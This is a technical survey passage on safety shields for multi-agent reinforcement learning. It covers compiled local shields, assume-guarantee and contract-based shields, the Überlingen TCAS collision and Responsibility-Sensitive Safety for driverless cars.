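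Some recent work brings back a model to recover a formal guarantee. *FORMULA* (2026) learns barrier functions for robots that move in formation. The whole group is safe if every robot meets its own safety condition, and the difficulty is ensuring that they all do. In *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues (2026) add a safety layer that uses a model to predict the agents' motion. It guarantees that the group can always return to safety, even when agents joining or leaving makes some unsafe behaviour temporarily unavoidable. They tested it on a platoon of miniature race cars. This guarantee is weaker than that of a classical shield, which never allows an unsafe state, and it again depends on an accurate model.

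## Using memory and a shared plan when observation is poor

Splitting a shield into local shields gives each agent one list of allowed actions per observation, or per short run of recent observations. This is of little use to an agent whose observation never changes. Yang and Yoshida's main example has two such "blind" agents. Agent 1 starts above a central cell and has to reach the cell below it. Agent 2 starts to the left of the central cell and has to reach the cell on the right, so their direct routes cross in the centre.

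Without memory, agent 1 can reach its target only if its single list of allowed actions contains "down", and agent 2 only if its list contains "right", but then both may enter the centre on the first step. Removing either action prevents this collision but also stops that agent from ever reaching its target. Yang and Yoshida conclude that no shield based on local observations alone is possible here. That is too strong if the rule only forbids collisions, because two lists containing only "stay" satisfy it. But no such shield can both prevent collisions and let both agents reach their targets.

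Blind agents can still count steps. If the designer knows where they start, a fixed timetable brings both to their targets.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Positions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | stay | agent 1 in the centre, agent 2 on the left |
| 2 | down | right | agent 1 at its target, agent 2 in the centre |
| 3 | stay | right | both at their targets |

Neither agent has to observe the other, because the step number tells each of them where the other is.

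### A language for safe plans

In Yang and Yoshida's method, the designer writes the safe course of events as a short program, and a compiler turns it into one local shield per agent. The language is a process algebra, a notation that builds up behaviour from a few basic pieces. Programs refer to full states, as an outside observer would see them, and the compiler works out what each agent can infer. A program P has one of these forms:

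- idle: the plan has ended successfully.
- fail: the plan has broken down.
- Sh.P: the next state must lie in the set Sh, and then P follows.
- P₁ ∥g P₂: if the current state lies in the set g, P₁ follows, and otherwise P₂ (a guarded choice).
- μX.P: P runs, and starts again whenever it reaches the marker X.

The timetable for the blind agents becomes

P = (Sh₁.Sh₂.Sh₃.idle) ∥g fail,

where g contains only the starting state, and Sh₁, Sh₂ and Sh₃ each contain one state, namely the positions after steps 1, 2 and 3. From any other starting state, the plan fails at once.

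Including more states in a set gives the agents more freedom at that step but may leave them less at the next. If the designer adds to Sh₁ the state in which agent 1 has not yet moved, agent 1 may wait on the first step. But the second step has to lead into Sh₂ from every state in Sh₁, and agent 1 cannot get from the top cell to the bottom one in a single move. No joint action works from both states, so the shield allows none at step 2. The extra freedom would be harmless if the agents could observe which of the two states they were in, since the program could then treat them as separate cases.

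### From the plan to local shields

Besides the program, the compiler needs the possible starting states, the joint actions that lead from one state to another, and the observations each agent may receive in each state. It doesn't need probabilities. The compilation has three stages.

1. The compiler turns the program into an automaton that follows the plan's progress. For the blind agents, the automaton moves from the start to the first stage of the plan if the initial state lies in g, to the second stage if the next state lies in Sh₁, and so on. Any state outside the required set sends it to fail.
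2. It builds a global machine, which receives the full state at each step and outputs one list of actions per agent. Suppose the current state may be any member of a set C and the next must lie in a set N. The compiler first collects the joint actions that work from everywhere in C:

   Â = ⋂ {joint actions that can lead from s into N : s ∈ C}

   Then it picks the largest product set U₁ × … × Uₙ inside Â, with a fixed rule for ties.
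3. It derives a local machine for each agent, which receives only that agent's observations. The agent cannot always tell which state the global machine is in, so the local machine keeps a belief set Bᵢ of the global machine's possible states. After each observation, it works out where the global machine could have moved and keeps the possibilities that fit. Agent i's list is the intersection of its lists over the belief set:

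   Lᵢ = ⋂ {Uᵢ(m) : m ∈ Bᵢ}

For the blind agents, Â contains a single joint action at every step, and the local machines output the timetable. Agent 1's lists are {down}, {down}, {stay}, and agent 2's are {stay}, {right}, {right}. After that, both agents' lists contain only "stay". Each local machine's observation never changes, so it only marks that another step has passed.

The plan also removes an obstacle to giving each agent its own single-observer shield. An agent can update its belief set without seeing the others' actions, because the plan restricts where those actions can have led.

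### Why the lists are safe, and when they are not

Yang and Yoshida do not state a safety theorem, but the argument follows from their definitions. Let m\* be the global machine's true state, and suppose that it belongs to every agent's belief set. Intersecting lists only removes actions, so Lᵢ ⊆ Uᵢ(m\*) for every agent, and therefore

L₁ × … × Lₙ ⊆ U₁(m\*) × … × Uₙ(m\*) ⊆ Â.

Every joint action the agents can form thus leads from the true state into the plan's next set. The global machine's new state is consistent with what the agents then observe, so it belongs to their new belief sets, and the argument applies again at the next step. The argument fails if any agent's list is empty, because that agent then has no certified action. It also fails if the true state drops out of a belief set, for instance because the model omits something that happens.

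The argument also assumes that each joint action has only one outcome. The formula for Â accepts a joint action that *can* lead into the next set. If a joint action could have several outcomes, the formula would have to require that all of them lie in the set, as the single-agent shield does.

Blind agents cannot detect that the plan has broken down. After the first step, an agent's belief set contains both fail and the planned stage, because its observation would be the same in either case. Yang and Yoshida treat fail as permitting every action, so it removes nothing from the intersection. If fail permitted no action, both agents would have empty lists of permitted actions from the second step on. A local machine reports a failure only when fail is the only possibility left, so the agents proceed as if the plan were on track. Suppose agent 1's wheels slip on the first step and it stays in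 place. On the second step, agent 1 moves down and agent 2 moves right, both into the centre, and they collide without either shield reporting a failure.

*Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) describes k-robust plans, which are computed centrally and leave enough room between agents that a delay of up to k steps causes no conflict. For k = 1, agent 2 would wait one step longer before entering the centre. But this helps only if agent 1 notices the slip and makes both of its moves a step late. A blind agent would not notice, and under its shield it would stop in the centre on the third step, just as agent 2 arrived.

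### Best and worst cases over all policies

A model checker can test the compiled shields before anyone deploys them. Yang and Yoshida pass the shielded model to PRISM, a program that computes probabilities of events in systems with both chance and choice. They leave the agents' choices open, so the result does not depend on what the agents have learned. As PRISM's *The P operator* explains, the program can return the minimum and maximum probability of an event over all policies. It can also produce a policy that attains either value, which gives the designer an example of how a shield can go wrong.

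The maximum probability of a collision is the important figure for safety, because if it is zero, no policy within the shields can cause one. A minimum of zero means only that some policy avoids collisions. The maximum also covers everything that agents with partial views could do, since a policy in a Markov decision process may use the full state. The minimum may require coordination that such agents could not achieve.

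For the blind agents, the minimum and maximum are both zero, for both collisions and shield failures. The two bounds must be equal here because every list contains exactly one action, so only one policy is possible. The figures also depend on the model. If agent 1 slipped on one move in ten and the designer included this in the model, the probability of a collision would be 0.18. The agents would collide if agent 1 slipped only on the first move and entered the centre together with agent 2, or slipped only on the second and was still there when agent 2 came in. Each case has probability 0.09.

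### How often teams arrive on small grids

For their experiments, Yang and Yoshida use two general programs that don't prescribe a route. The first is a loop around a single requirement:

P₁ = μX.S_safe.X,

where S_safe is the set of all states in which no two agents share a cell. This looks permissive, but the compiler keeps only joint actions that work from every state in the set. For almost any move, there is some safe state in which it would cause a collision, so the agents can often do nothing but stay where they are. P₁ is the cautious shield.

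The permissive shield, P₂, also requires the next state to be safe, but it sorts the states into one branch for each joint observation, the list of what all the agents observe. A joint action then has to work from only the states in one branch, so the compiler has many more to choose from. An agent doesn't know the others' observations, so its local machine still has to intersect the action lists from all the branches that fit its own observation.

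The table gives results for agents that pick at random from their lists, or from all five actions if they have no shield. The 4 × 4 grids have nine obstacles and seven free cells, and the 3 × 3 grids have three obstacles and six free cells. The last column, which is not in the paper, is 100% minus the other three figures, assuming each run has only one outcome.

| Grid and agents | Viewing radius | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All arrive | None of these |
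|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, two | – | none | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% | 0% |
| 4 × 4, two | 2 | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% | 94.9% |
| 4 × 4, two | 2 | permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| 4 × 4, two | 1 | permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% | 9.4% |
| 4 × 4, two | 0 | permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% | 38.0% |
| 3 × 3, three | – | none | 98.6% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 3 × 3, three | 1 | permissive | 0% | 36.3% | 29.2% | 34.5% |
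| 4 × 4, three | – | none | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| 4 × 4, three | 1 | permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% | 33.0% |
| 4 × 4, three | 2 | permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% | 44.5% |

For two agents that can see at least one cell away, the permissive shield prevents every collision, never fails, and more than triples the share of random teams that arrive. More teams arrive because the shield prevents collisions that would have ended their attempts.

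The cautious shield never fails either, but about 95% of two-agent teams and 98 to 99% of three-agent teams never arrive. A larger viewing radius makes almost no difference. With two agents, 4.6% of teams arrive at radius 0, 5.5% at radius 1 and 5.1% at radius 2. One would expect this from a program with no branches, because the local machines have no choices that a better observation could inform.

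With three agents on the larger grid, increasing the observation radius from 1 to 2 cuts shield failures under the permissive shield by 39 percentage points but raises arrivals by only 28 points. The share of runs with no recorded outcome grows from 33.0% to 44.5%. Better observation therefore turns some failures into runs in which the agents stay safe but never finish.

Yang and Yoshida do not separate standoffs from aimless movement in these runs. They also do not give the number of runs or a time limit, so some of the teams may have just been slow. But nearly all of the unshielded runs ended in a collision or an arrival, so the runs were evidently long enough for random movement to produce one or the other. This suggests that many of the unfinished shielded teams were stuck.

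The experiments show less about memory than the blind example does. The only set P₁ and P₂ require is the set of all safe states, so a pass through the loop records nothing about where the agents have been. As the programs are defined, the lists seem to depend mainly on the latest observation. The blind agents' timetable, by contrast, works only because each stage of the plan specifies a different set.

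### What "zero collisions" means when a shield can fail

Neither shield allowed a collision in any setting, but this result is less reassuring where the shield can fail. A shield fails when an agent's local machine cannot certify any action. A real robot would still have to do something, even if only stay put, and another robot might be about to enter its cell. The other robots cannot communicate, so they would not know about the failure and would keep choosing from their own lists of certified actions.

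For three agents with radius 1 on the 4 × 4 grid, the shield fails in 41.4% of runs. A deployed team would collide in between 0% and 41.4% of runs, depending on how often the default action taken after a failure was safe. Even the upper figure is far below the 96.9% of runs in which unshielded agents collide, but it does not guarantee safety. For two agents with radius 1 or 2, the shield never failed in the runs Yang and Yoshida tested, so the collision rate of zero needs no such adjustment. However, a zero from simulated runs does not rule out rare failures, and they report PRISM's bounds only for the blind agents.

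The SAT method that Melcer and colleagues use either rules out empty lists of allowed actions before deployment or produces no shield. Yang and Yoshida's compiler always produces local machines, though some may run out of allowed actions during an episode. The compiler therefore lets a designer use a plan that works in most situations, but the agents may not discover that the plan fails to cover a situation until they are in it.

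Some of these failures may be avoidable. The compiler picks the largest product set for each case separately, without checking whether an agent's lists for different cases overlap. In the "alike" and "different" example, its tie-breaking rule may leave agent 2 with an empty list even though other choices would work. Yang and Yoshida suggest using the SAT method for this step in future. Until someone does, we can't tell from their failure rates how many failures poor observation makes unavoidable.

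### Agents that learn

Yang and Yoshida also trained two agents with Q-learning on 3 × 3 grids with varying numbers of obstacles. The agents had a viewing radius of 1. The shields never failed in this setting.

One pair of agents learned only to reach their targets, and a second pair also received a penalty for collisions. Both pairs collided less as training went on. The penalized pair's collisions fell faster, but it reached its targets slightly less often. Agents with either shield never collided during training. Under the cautious shield, trained agents did only a little better than random ones, because the shield left them almost nothing to decide.

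The permissive shield gave the highest arrival rates, both when the agents trained with it and when the researchers added it to agents that had trained without a shield. So here a designer could add the shield late without losing much. Removing a shield is riskier, as Melcer and colleagues found when agents that had trained with shields continued without them. This arrival-rate comparison covers only an easy case, however, and doesn't show how agents learn in teams of three or with no view of their neighbours, where the permissive shield often fails.

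### Swaps and crowded maps

The collision rule in these experiments allows swaps. Stern and colleagues report that most search-based path-finding methods forbid swaps but let an agent enter a cell that another is just leaving. Other methods also forbid this following move. The blind agents' timetable includes a following move, because agent 2 enters the centre in the same step as agent 1 leaves it. If following were forbidden, agent 2 would have to wait one more step, and the plan would take four steps instead of three.

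Swaps probably affect the grid results a good deal. With only seven free cells on a 4 × 4 grid, many maps are mostly narrow passages, where agents that meet head-on can pass each other only by swapping. If swaps counted as collisions, the shields would have to block them, and fewer teams would arrive. The arrival rate of 92.9% therefore doesn't apply to robots that take up space.

The grids are also very small. Yang and Yoshida mention tests on 5 × 5 grids but give no numerical results for them. On a 4 × 4 grid, an agent near the middle with a viewing radius of 2 can see most of the map, so these tests don't show how the method works when most of the map is out of sight.

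### Who writes the plan, and how large it gets

The blind agents can act without observing because the designer has put the necessary knowledge into the plan, including their exact starting positions. On a map with seven free cells, two agents can start in 42 ways. A designer can write a branch for each, but blind agents cannot tell which branch applies, so their lists must work for all 42 starts. The designer avoids this work with P₂, which is the same for every map but needs a branch for every joint observation. With ten possible observations per agent, that is 100 branches for two agents and 1,000 for three.

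A global machine with k states allows up to 2ᵏ belief sets. The one for the blind agents has six states and therefore 64 subsets, although each local machine uses only five of them. The global machine may itself be large, because its states contain sets of world states. Even for one agent with a partial view, Carr and colleagues describe shield synthesis as EXPTIME-complete, which means that the computing time must grow exponentially in the worst case. A plan with a few well-chosen stages keeps the machines small, but the designer has to find those stages. Yang and Yoshida hope to reduce this work by combining their method with Melcer and colleagues' learned shields, although these require every agent to see the full state and do not guarantee safety.

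For a single controller, software can already work out what to remember. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, give the example of a robot that moves towards a wall with two doors, one at heights between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. A beacon reports the robot's height once, with an error of either +1 or −1, and the robot never learns which. A reading of 1.5 means that its height is either 0.5 or 2.5, and both are within a door. The robot can get through a door by remembering the reading, adding its later movements and steering the total to between 1 and 2. Remembering only that the height is between 0.5 and 2.5 would not be enough, because that range includes the wall between the doors.

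Their tool, Verena, searches for such a memory rule and then solves an ordinary safety game over the remembered values. It solved 29 of 30 test problems, either by finding a strategy or by proving that none exists, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. The problems involve continuous positions and actions, so a full list of belief sets would be infinite. But the robot can keep its total up to date only because it knows every movement that changes its height. In a team, the relevant quantities also change with the other agents' actions, which depend on what those agents remember. A tool for teams would have to find all the agents' memory rules together, which a designer now does by hand when writing the shared plan.

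## Guarantees that rely on the other agents' behaviour

Under the blind agents' timetable, agent 2 enters the centre on the second step, which is safe only because agent 1 leaves it in the same step. Useful safety guarantees for one agent in a group usually depend in this way on the others doing their part. A designer who uses such guarantees has to make sure that the agents' promises support one another and consider what happens when an agent breaks one.

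### A car that cannot protect itself

Brorholt and colleagues study a line of ten cars in a single lane. The environment drives the front car, and an agent drives each of the nine followers. Once a second, each agent brakes, accelerates or holds its speed. It observes its own car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between the two cars. Every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres. If two cars touch, both break down, stop and no longer respond to their agents.

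If each car is responsible for the gap in front of it, the last car in the line has a local shield, but a car in the middle does not, because the car behind may run into it. The middle car would then stand still, unable to react if the car ahead reversed into it or drove more than 200 metres away. Letting the middle car observe the gap behind it doesn't help, because it could escape only by speeding up, and there may be no room ahead.

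The calculation fails because it treats the car behind as hostile. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each car assume that the car behind keeps its distance, as human drivers do. The designer can then leave crashes from behind out of the middle car's model, and a local shield exists. The assumption is justified because the car behind has a shield that enforces it.

### Promises in a fixed order

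This is an example of assume-guarantee reasoning, an established method for verifying programs with several components. The verifier proves that each component guarantees some property under an assumption about the others, then shows that the other components meet that assumption.

Let φᵢ be agent i's obligation, meaning the set of states in which it has to keep the system. In the platoon, the agents are numbered from the back, and φᵢ covers the gap in front of car i. The designer computes the shields in order:

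1. Agent 1's shield must guarantee φ₁ whatever the other agents do.
2. Agent 2's shield must guarantee φ₂ in a model that leaves out everything incompatible with φ₁.
3. Each later agent's shield must guarantee its own obligation in a model that leaves out everything incompatible with the earlier obligations.

The theorem states that if all these shields exist and together always leave at least one joint action, the system meets every obligation.

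The proof takes the agents one at a time. Agent 1's shield enforces φ₁ without relying on the other agents. While that shield is running, agent 2's model includes everything the real system can do. The real system may have fewer behaviours than the model, but removing behaviours never makes a safe system unsafe, so agent 2's shield enforces φ₂. The same argument then applies to each later agent in turn. It requires agent 2's model to include every action compatible with satisfying φ₁ forever, not just those that agent 1's shield allows.

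An obligation may have to be stricter than the team's rule. In a second case study, ten chemical production units pass material to one another and to two consumers. Each agent controls the flow into its tank but cannot stop others from drawing on it. No tank may overflow, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must not run dry. Unit 9's external supplier cannot always cover the demand, so its agent needs the units upstream to have material left. The designers therefore oblige all ten agents to keep their units from running dry, although the team's rule requires this only for units 9 and 10.

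The designer has to find these obligations by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art".

### Why two agents cannot simply vouch for each other

The order prevents a circular argument that is unsound in general. Suppose one empty cell separates the two robots in the corridor, and the designer lets each robot assume that the other will prevent collisions. Each robot's model then contains no collisions, so both shields permit a step into the empty cell, and the robots collide. Each shield guarantees that there will be no collision if the other robot prevents one, but these two conditional guarantees together do not rule out a collision.

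In the fixed order, robot 1 has to start with a guarantee it can meet without relying on robot 2, for example never to enter the gap when a single cell separates the robots. Robot 2 can then rely on this guarantee.

### What the order saves

Computing local shields one at a time is much faster than computing a central shield. With only three cars, two of them controlled by agents, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing the central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds. All nine followers have the same task and can use copies of that shield, so a longer platoon needs no further computation.

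The guarantees also simplify learning. Because the shields prevent the car behind from hitting it, a car's experience depends only on the cars ahead. The agents can therefore learn one after another from the front of the line to the back, each training behind cars whose behaviour no longer changes. The guarantees depend on one another in the reverse order.

Each car's score is the sum of the gaps it leaves over 100 seconds, so lower is better. Dividing the total score of all nine cars by nine and then by 100 gives a rough average gap.

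| Method | Total cost | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions within the shields | 71,871 | 80 m |
| Shielded agents that learn in sequence | 26,435 | 29 m |
| Best run of MAPPO, without shields | 16,854 | 19 m |

A single shielded learner that chose actions for all nine cars did only slightly better than random, probably because it had too many joint actions to explore. MAPPO, a standard multi-agent learning algorithm, was trained with a penalty for unsafe states instead of a shield. In its best run, the cars drove closest together, but they risked crashing. Many other MAPPO runs had costs above 100,000, mostly from penalties, and many episodes were still unsafe after training.

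In the chemical plant, the local shields took less than a second to compute. Material cost 172 when the agents learned in sequence, compared with 292 for a single shielded learner and 291 for MAPPO. But learning in sequence does not guarantee the best result for the team, because each agent minimises only its own cost.

### When no agent can go first

Some guarantees cannot be ordered so that each relies only on earlier ones. Suppose four robots fill a 2 × 2 block of cells enclosed by walls, and each has to reach the opposite corner. They may not share or swap cells, and a robot that collides breaks down. If all four move clockwise twice, they all arrive. But each robot can guarantee a clockwise move only if the robot ahead frees its cell, and that robot depends on the next one, all the way round the block.

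Adalat and colleagues allow mutual reliance of this kind by checking all the promises at once. An obligation in their method is a logical formula about the events one agent is responsible for, such as "always p" or "p until q". A contract contains one obligation per agent. The method checks a contract as follows:

1. It checks that the obligations together imply the team's safety rule.
2. It translates each obligation into an automaton, which moves to a bad state as soon as nothing that happens later could still satisfy the obligation.
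3. It combines the automata with the environment. A state of this product has the form x = (s, q₁, …, qₙ), where s is the state of the environment and qᵢ is the state of agent i's automaton.
4. It starts with the set W₀ of all product states and repeatedly removes states that the team cannot safely occupy:

   Wₖ₊₁ = {x : no qᵢ is bad, and at x some non-empty product set has all its possible outcomes in Wₖ}

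5. When a round removes nothing, the method has found its final set, W. It certifies the contract if the initial state belongs to W. In each state of W, the agents' lists come from one of the product sets that passed the test in step 4.

For the four robots, the product set passes when "clockwise" is the only action on each list. Every outcome leads to another full block in which no robots have collided, and the same lists work there.

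The soundness proof proceeds one time step at a time, rather than one agent at a time. As with a single agent's shield, a team that starts in W stays there if every agent chooses only actions on its list. No automaton then reaches a bad state, so all the obligations hold, which means the safety rule holds too. The agents can rely on one another because the method has already checked every combination of actions on their lists. In the flawed corridor argument, nobody checked the combination in which both robots step forward.

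This guarantee requires a central computation. A product set may contain a single joint action, so a state passes the test in step 4 exactly when at least one joint action keeps the team in Wₖ. W is therefore the winning region of an ordinary central shield for the combined obligations, and computing it causes the same state explosion. The paper's six tasks each have only two or three learning agents, and its version of the platoon has two followers, compared with nine in the original.

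### Holding the doors

In the task with two door-holders and a runner, called Pressure Plate, cautious lists keep the runner out of the doorways. A certified contract instead contains three obligations:

- Holder 1 never abandons its plate before the runner reaches the goal.
- Holder 2 does the same with its own plate.
- The runner always keeps a way back until it reaches the goal.

Once a holder stands on its plate, its list excludes moving off, because that would put its automaton into a bad state. Every combination of the remaining actions leaves the door open, so the runner's list can include the step into the doorway.

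The runner relies on the holders to stay on their plates, which they can do whatever the other agents do. An ordered proof that began with the holders could therefore justify the same promises. This example shows the value of an extra promise, but not the value of circular reasoning.

### Searching for contracts

Adalat and colleagues generate contracts automatically from short formulas and keep those that pass the check. The last column of the table shows how many of the kept contracts have obligations stricter than the team's safety rule.

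| Task | Safety rule | Contracts searched | Certified | Stricter than the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | every gap stays within its limits | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector | reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Flatland | no train gets stuck in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | no attempt to load food fails | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Pressure Plate | the runner keeps a way back | 2 | 1 | 1 |
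| Warehouse | no robot keeps blocking a carrier | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

No ordinary factorised shield, meaning one made of cautious lists, exists for Connector, Pressure Plate or the warehouse. In Connector, for example, two agents lay paths across a 5 × 5 grid, and one of them has reserved the central cell. It has no action that could stop the other agent from entering that cell, so the other agent has to guarantee that it will stay out.

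The team then learns which certified contract to use. It trains under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, records the average return, and chooses the next contract by the score

recent average return + β√(log(1 + N) / N_C).

Here N_C is the number of recent blocks under that contract, N is the number of recent blocks under all contracts (counted as at least 1), and β sets how much the team favours contracts it has rarely tried. Older blocks count for less because the agents' behaviour keeps improving. The agents switch contracts only between episodes because the method certifies each contract from the initial state. They must communicate to agree on a switch, but they need no communication during an episode.

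Agents with contract shields earned more reward than agents with ordinary factorised shields in the cases where the ordinary shields could be used. Their results came close to those of a shielded learner that controls the whole team centrally. Each result comes from three runs. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, not counting the search for contracts.

### What a contract adds

The agents still choose independently from local lists, so the joint actions that can occur form a product set. A contract helps to choose among safe product sets but cannot make a larger one safe. In the paper's two-agent example, where only (1,1) is unsafe, agent 2 promises always to choose 0, so agent 1 can choose freely. The greedy splitting algorithm of Melcer and colleagues produces the same lists if it starts from (0,0) and considers agent 1 first.

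Splitting may still work on the three tasks that have no ordinary factorised shield. If every agent sees the full state and a central shield exists, the trivial solution of allowing one joint action per state always works. Adalat and colleagues compare 15 algorithms, but none uses greedy splitting, so their experiments show that contracts are better than cautious lists without testing contracts against a good split.

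In the warehouse, a shield exists because the method fixes all the robots' lists together. Extra promises cannot explain it, since none of the contracts the method kept is stricter than the safety rule. The method's main advantage over a single run of greedy splitting is that it offers several sets of lists to choose from based on the team's reward. A designer could try something similar by splitting the central shield several times, with different starting actions and orders.

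Adalat and colleagues also prove that the method can preserve the best safe behaviour. If a best safe policy exists that always takes the same joint action in the same state, and some certified contract allows it, then the best policy available across all certified contracts is just as good. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that such a contract exists. A contract that leaves each agent only its optimal action would satisfy the assumption, but the search would then have to find the solution before learning begins. The theorem also does not guarantee that the learning procedure will pick the right contract or learn the best policy under it.

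Finally, the theory assumes that policies can use the full state. If agents have less information, each must be able to work out its own list from the active contract and its own observation history to use the shields. Adalat and colleagues state this condition but give no method for meeting it when agents have different views. In Pressure Plate, for example, the runner must be able to tell when its list includes the doorway. If two situations look the same to the runner but require different lists, the designer again has to intersect the lists, which may leave no actions.

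### When an agent breaks its part

Both proofs require each agent to take only actions on its list. An agent may fail to do so because its brakes fail, it has no shield, or somebody has given it a conflicting order. How much of the guarantee is then lost depends on the structure of the proof.

In the ordered proof, each guarantee depends only on the agents earlier in the order. If car 5's shield fails, cars 6 to 9 lose their guarantees, but cars 1 to 4 behind it keep theirs because their shields already allow for anything car 5 might do in the model. In the circular proof, every guarantee depends on the whole team, so a single agent that takes an action outside its list invalidates the proof for everyone. Some agents may still be safe in practice, but the certificate does not show which ones.

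A designer could also require the team to tolerate up to k agents that ignore their lists. For every group D of at most k agents, the lists would then have to satisfy

∏ Uᵢ (for i not in D) × ∏ Aᵢ (for i in D) ⊆ Safe(s),

where Aᵢ contains all of agent i's local actions and Safe(s) also allows for the same agents misbehaving later. With k = 0, this is the ordinary product-set condition, and with k = n − 1, it is the cautious reading.

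Suppose three agents share a free cell that at most one may enter. If all their lists contain only "wait", the team tolerates one disobedient agent, since it would enter alone. It cannot tolerate two, because both might enter. In Pressure Plate, tolerating even one disobedient holder requires the runner to stay out of the doorways again. A middle car in the platoon cannot tolerate a disobedient car behind it.

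Another approach lets the group recover after a disturbance. The predictive safety layer of Ohnemus and colleagues (2026) guarantees that the group returns to safety when agents join or leave. But the agents that remain still have to follow the layer's commands, and recovery comes too late if the disturbance itself causes a collision.

### Two aircraft over Überlingen

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives aircraft paired obligations. Each aircraft's computer tracks others nearby through their radio transponders. If two aircraft are about to pass too close, their computers coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pairing matters because two aircraft at the same height stay at the same height if both climb or both descend at the same rate.

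On 1 July 2002, this system failed to prevent a collision near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were flying on crossing routes at about 36,000 feet. Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
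| 21:34:49 | the controller orders a descent | – |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises a climb, but the crew begins to descend | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew follows within seconds |
| 21:35:03 | the controller repeats the order | – |
| 21:35:10 | – | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb, but the descent continues | – |
| 21:35:32 | collision at 34,890 feet | collision at 34,890 feet |

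All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS advice. The controller's plan, in which the Tupolev descended and the Boeing stayed level, would probably have prevented the collision too. But the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's plan while the Boeing's crew followed the TCAS plan, so the aircraft collided even though the Boeing's crew did what its own system required. The same failure can occur when agents take their lists from different safe product sets.

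The BFU found that the international and national regulations on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew did not simply disregard a clear rule. TCAS was designed for only one response, however. According to the investigators' report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, a crew that receives such an advisory has to follow it, even if it contradicts a controller's instructions. A contract between agents therefore also has to specify which instruction takes priority when someone outside the contract gives a different one.

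The controller did not know that TCAS had told the Boeing to descend. TCAS could not yet send its advice to the ground automatically, and the controller did not hear the Boeing's crew report their descent 13 seconds before the collision. Maintenance work had also disabled a visual collision warning and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call Zurich eleven times but could not get through.

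Eurocontrol also tested a TCAS modification that existed before the accident. It would have reversed the system's advice once it became clear that both aircraft were descending, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed the new instruction. A backup of this kind changes one agent's obligation when the other breaks its own, but it works only if enough time remains to detect the breach and respond.

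### Rules for cars that others may hit

Driverless cars share the road with drivers who have no shield. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider a car surrounded by others on a busy highway. No action it takes can ensure that nobody hits it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay off the road. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is therefore designed to ensure that a car never causes an accident, though it may still be in one caused by others.

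The model turns common-sense duties, such as not hitting anyone from behind, into formulas. In a single lane, the car behind must keep at least the distance

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During this time it may accelerate by at most a, and afterwards it must brake by at least b. The front car may brake by at most B. The formula compares the distances the two cars cover before they stop, in the worst case that these limits allow.

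Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car then needs up to 159 metres to stop and the front car at least 56, so the safe distance is about 103 metres. If the front car brakes at 10 instead of 8, it stops in 11 fewer metres, and the rear car may hit it even at the prescribed distance. To be safe however hard the front car brakes, the rear car would need a gap of 159 metres, as if the front car were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these limits, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

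If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake after its response time, and the front car must not brake harder than its limit. Similar rules cover sideways movement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur on a road with parallel lanes if every car follows these rules. The proof considers two cars at a time. Each car determines its required response to every other car separately and follows the strictest.

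This works only because the duties do not conflict. Suppose the front car also had to speed up when another car approached quickly from behind. If the car ahead of it were braking, the front car would have to accelerate and brake at once, which is impossible. Where roads cross or merge, even the original duties can conflict, so the model adds right-of-way rules.

When another driver breaks the rules, a car must still avoid a crash if it can do so by swerving or braking without breaking its duties to anyone else. The calculation assumes that the other driver continues as before. If no such manoeuvre exists, the car may be hit, but under the model it is not to blame.

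*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the model as requiring cars to avoid aggressive driving but permitting assertive driving. Cars need this permission because a car that allowed for every possible mistake by others would hardly be able to move in traffic. The model gives cars more freedom than a rule that cautious would, but leaves them exposed to some of those mistakes.

The part about blame is also less rigorous than the part about collisions. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, argues only informally that a car following the rules meets its responsibilities, because the principles of responsibility have no formal definition. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) adds delays to the information cars receive about one another. Two cars in the same accident may then disagree about the moment the situation became dangerous, which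 the original model uses to determine who responded wrongly. It is also not obvious that every accident has such a moment.
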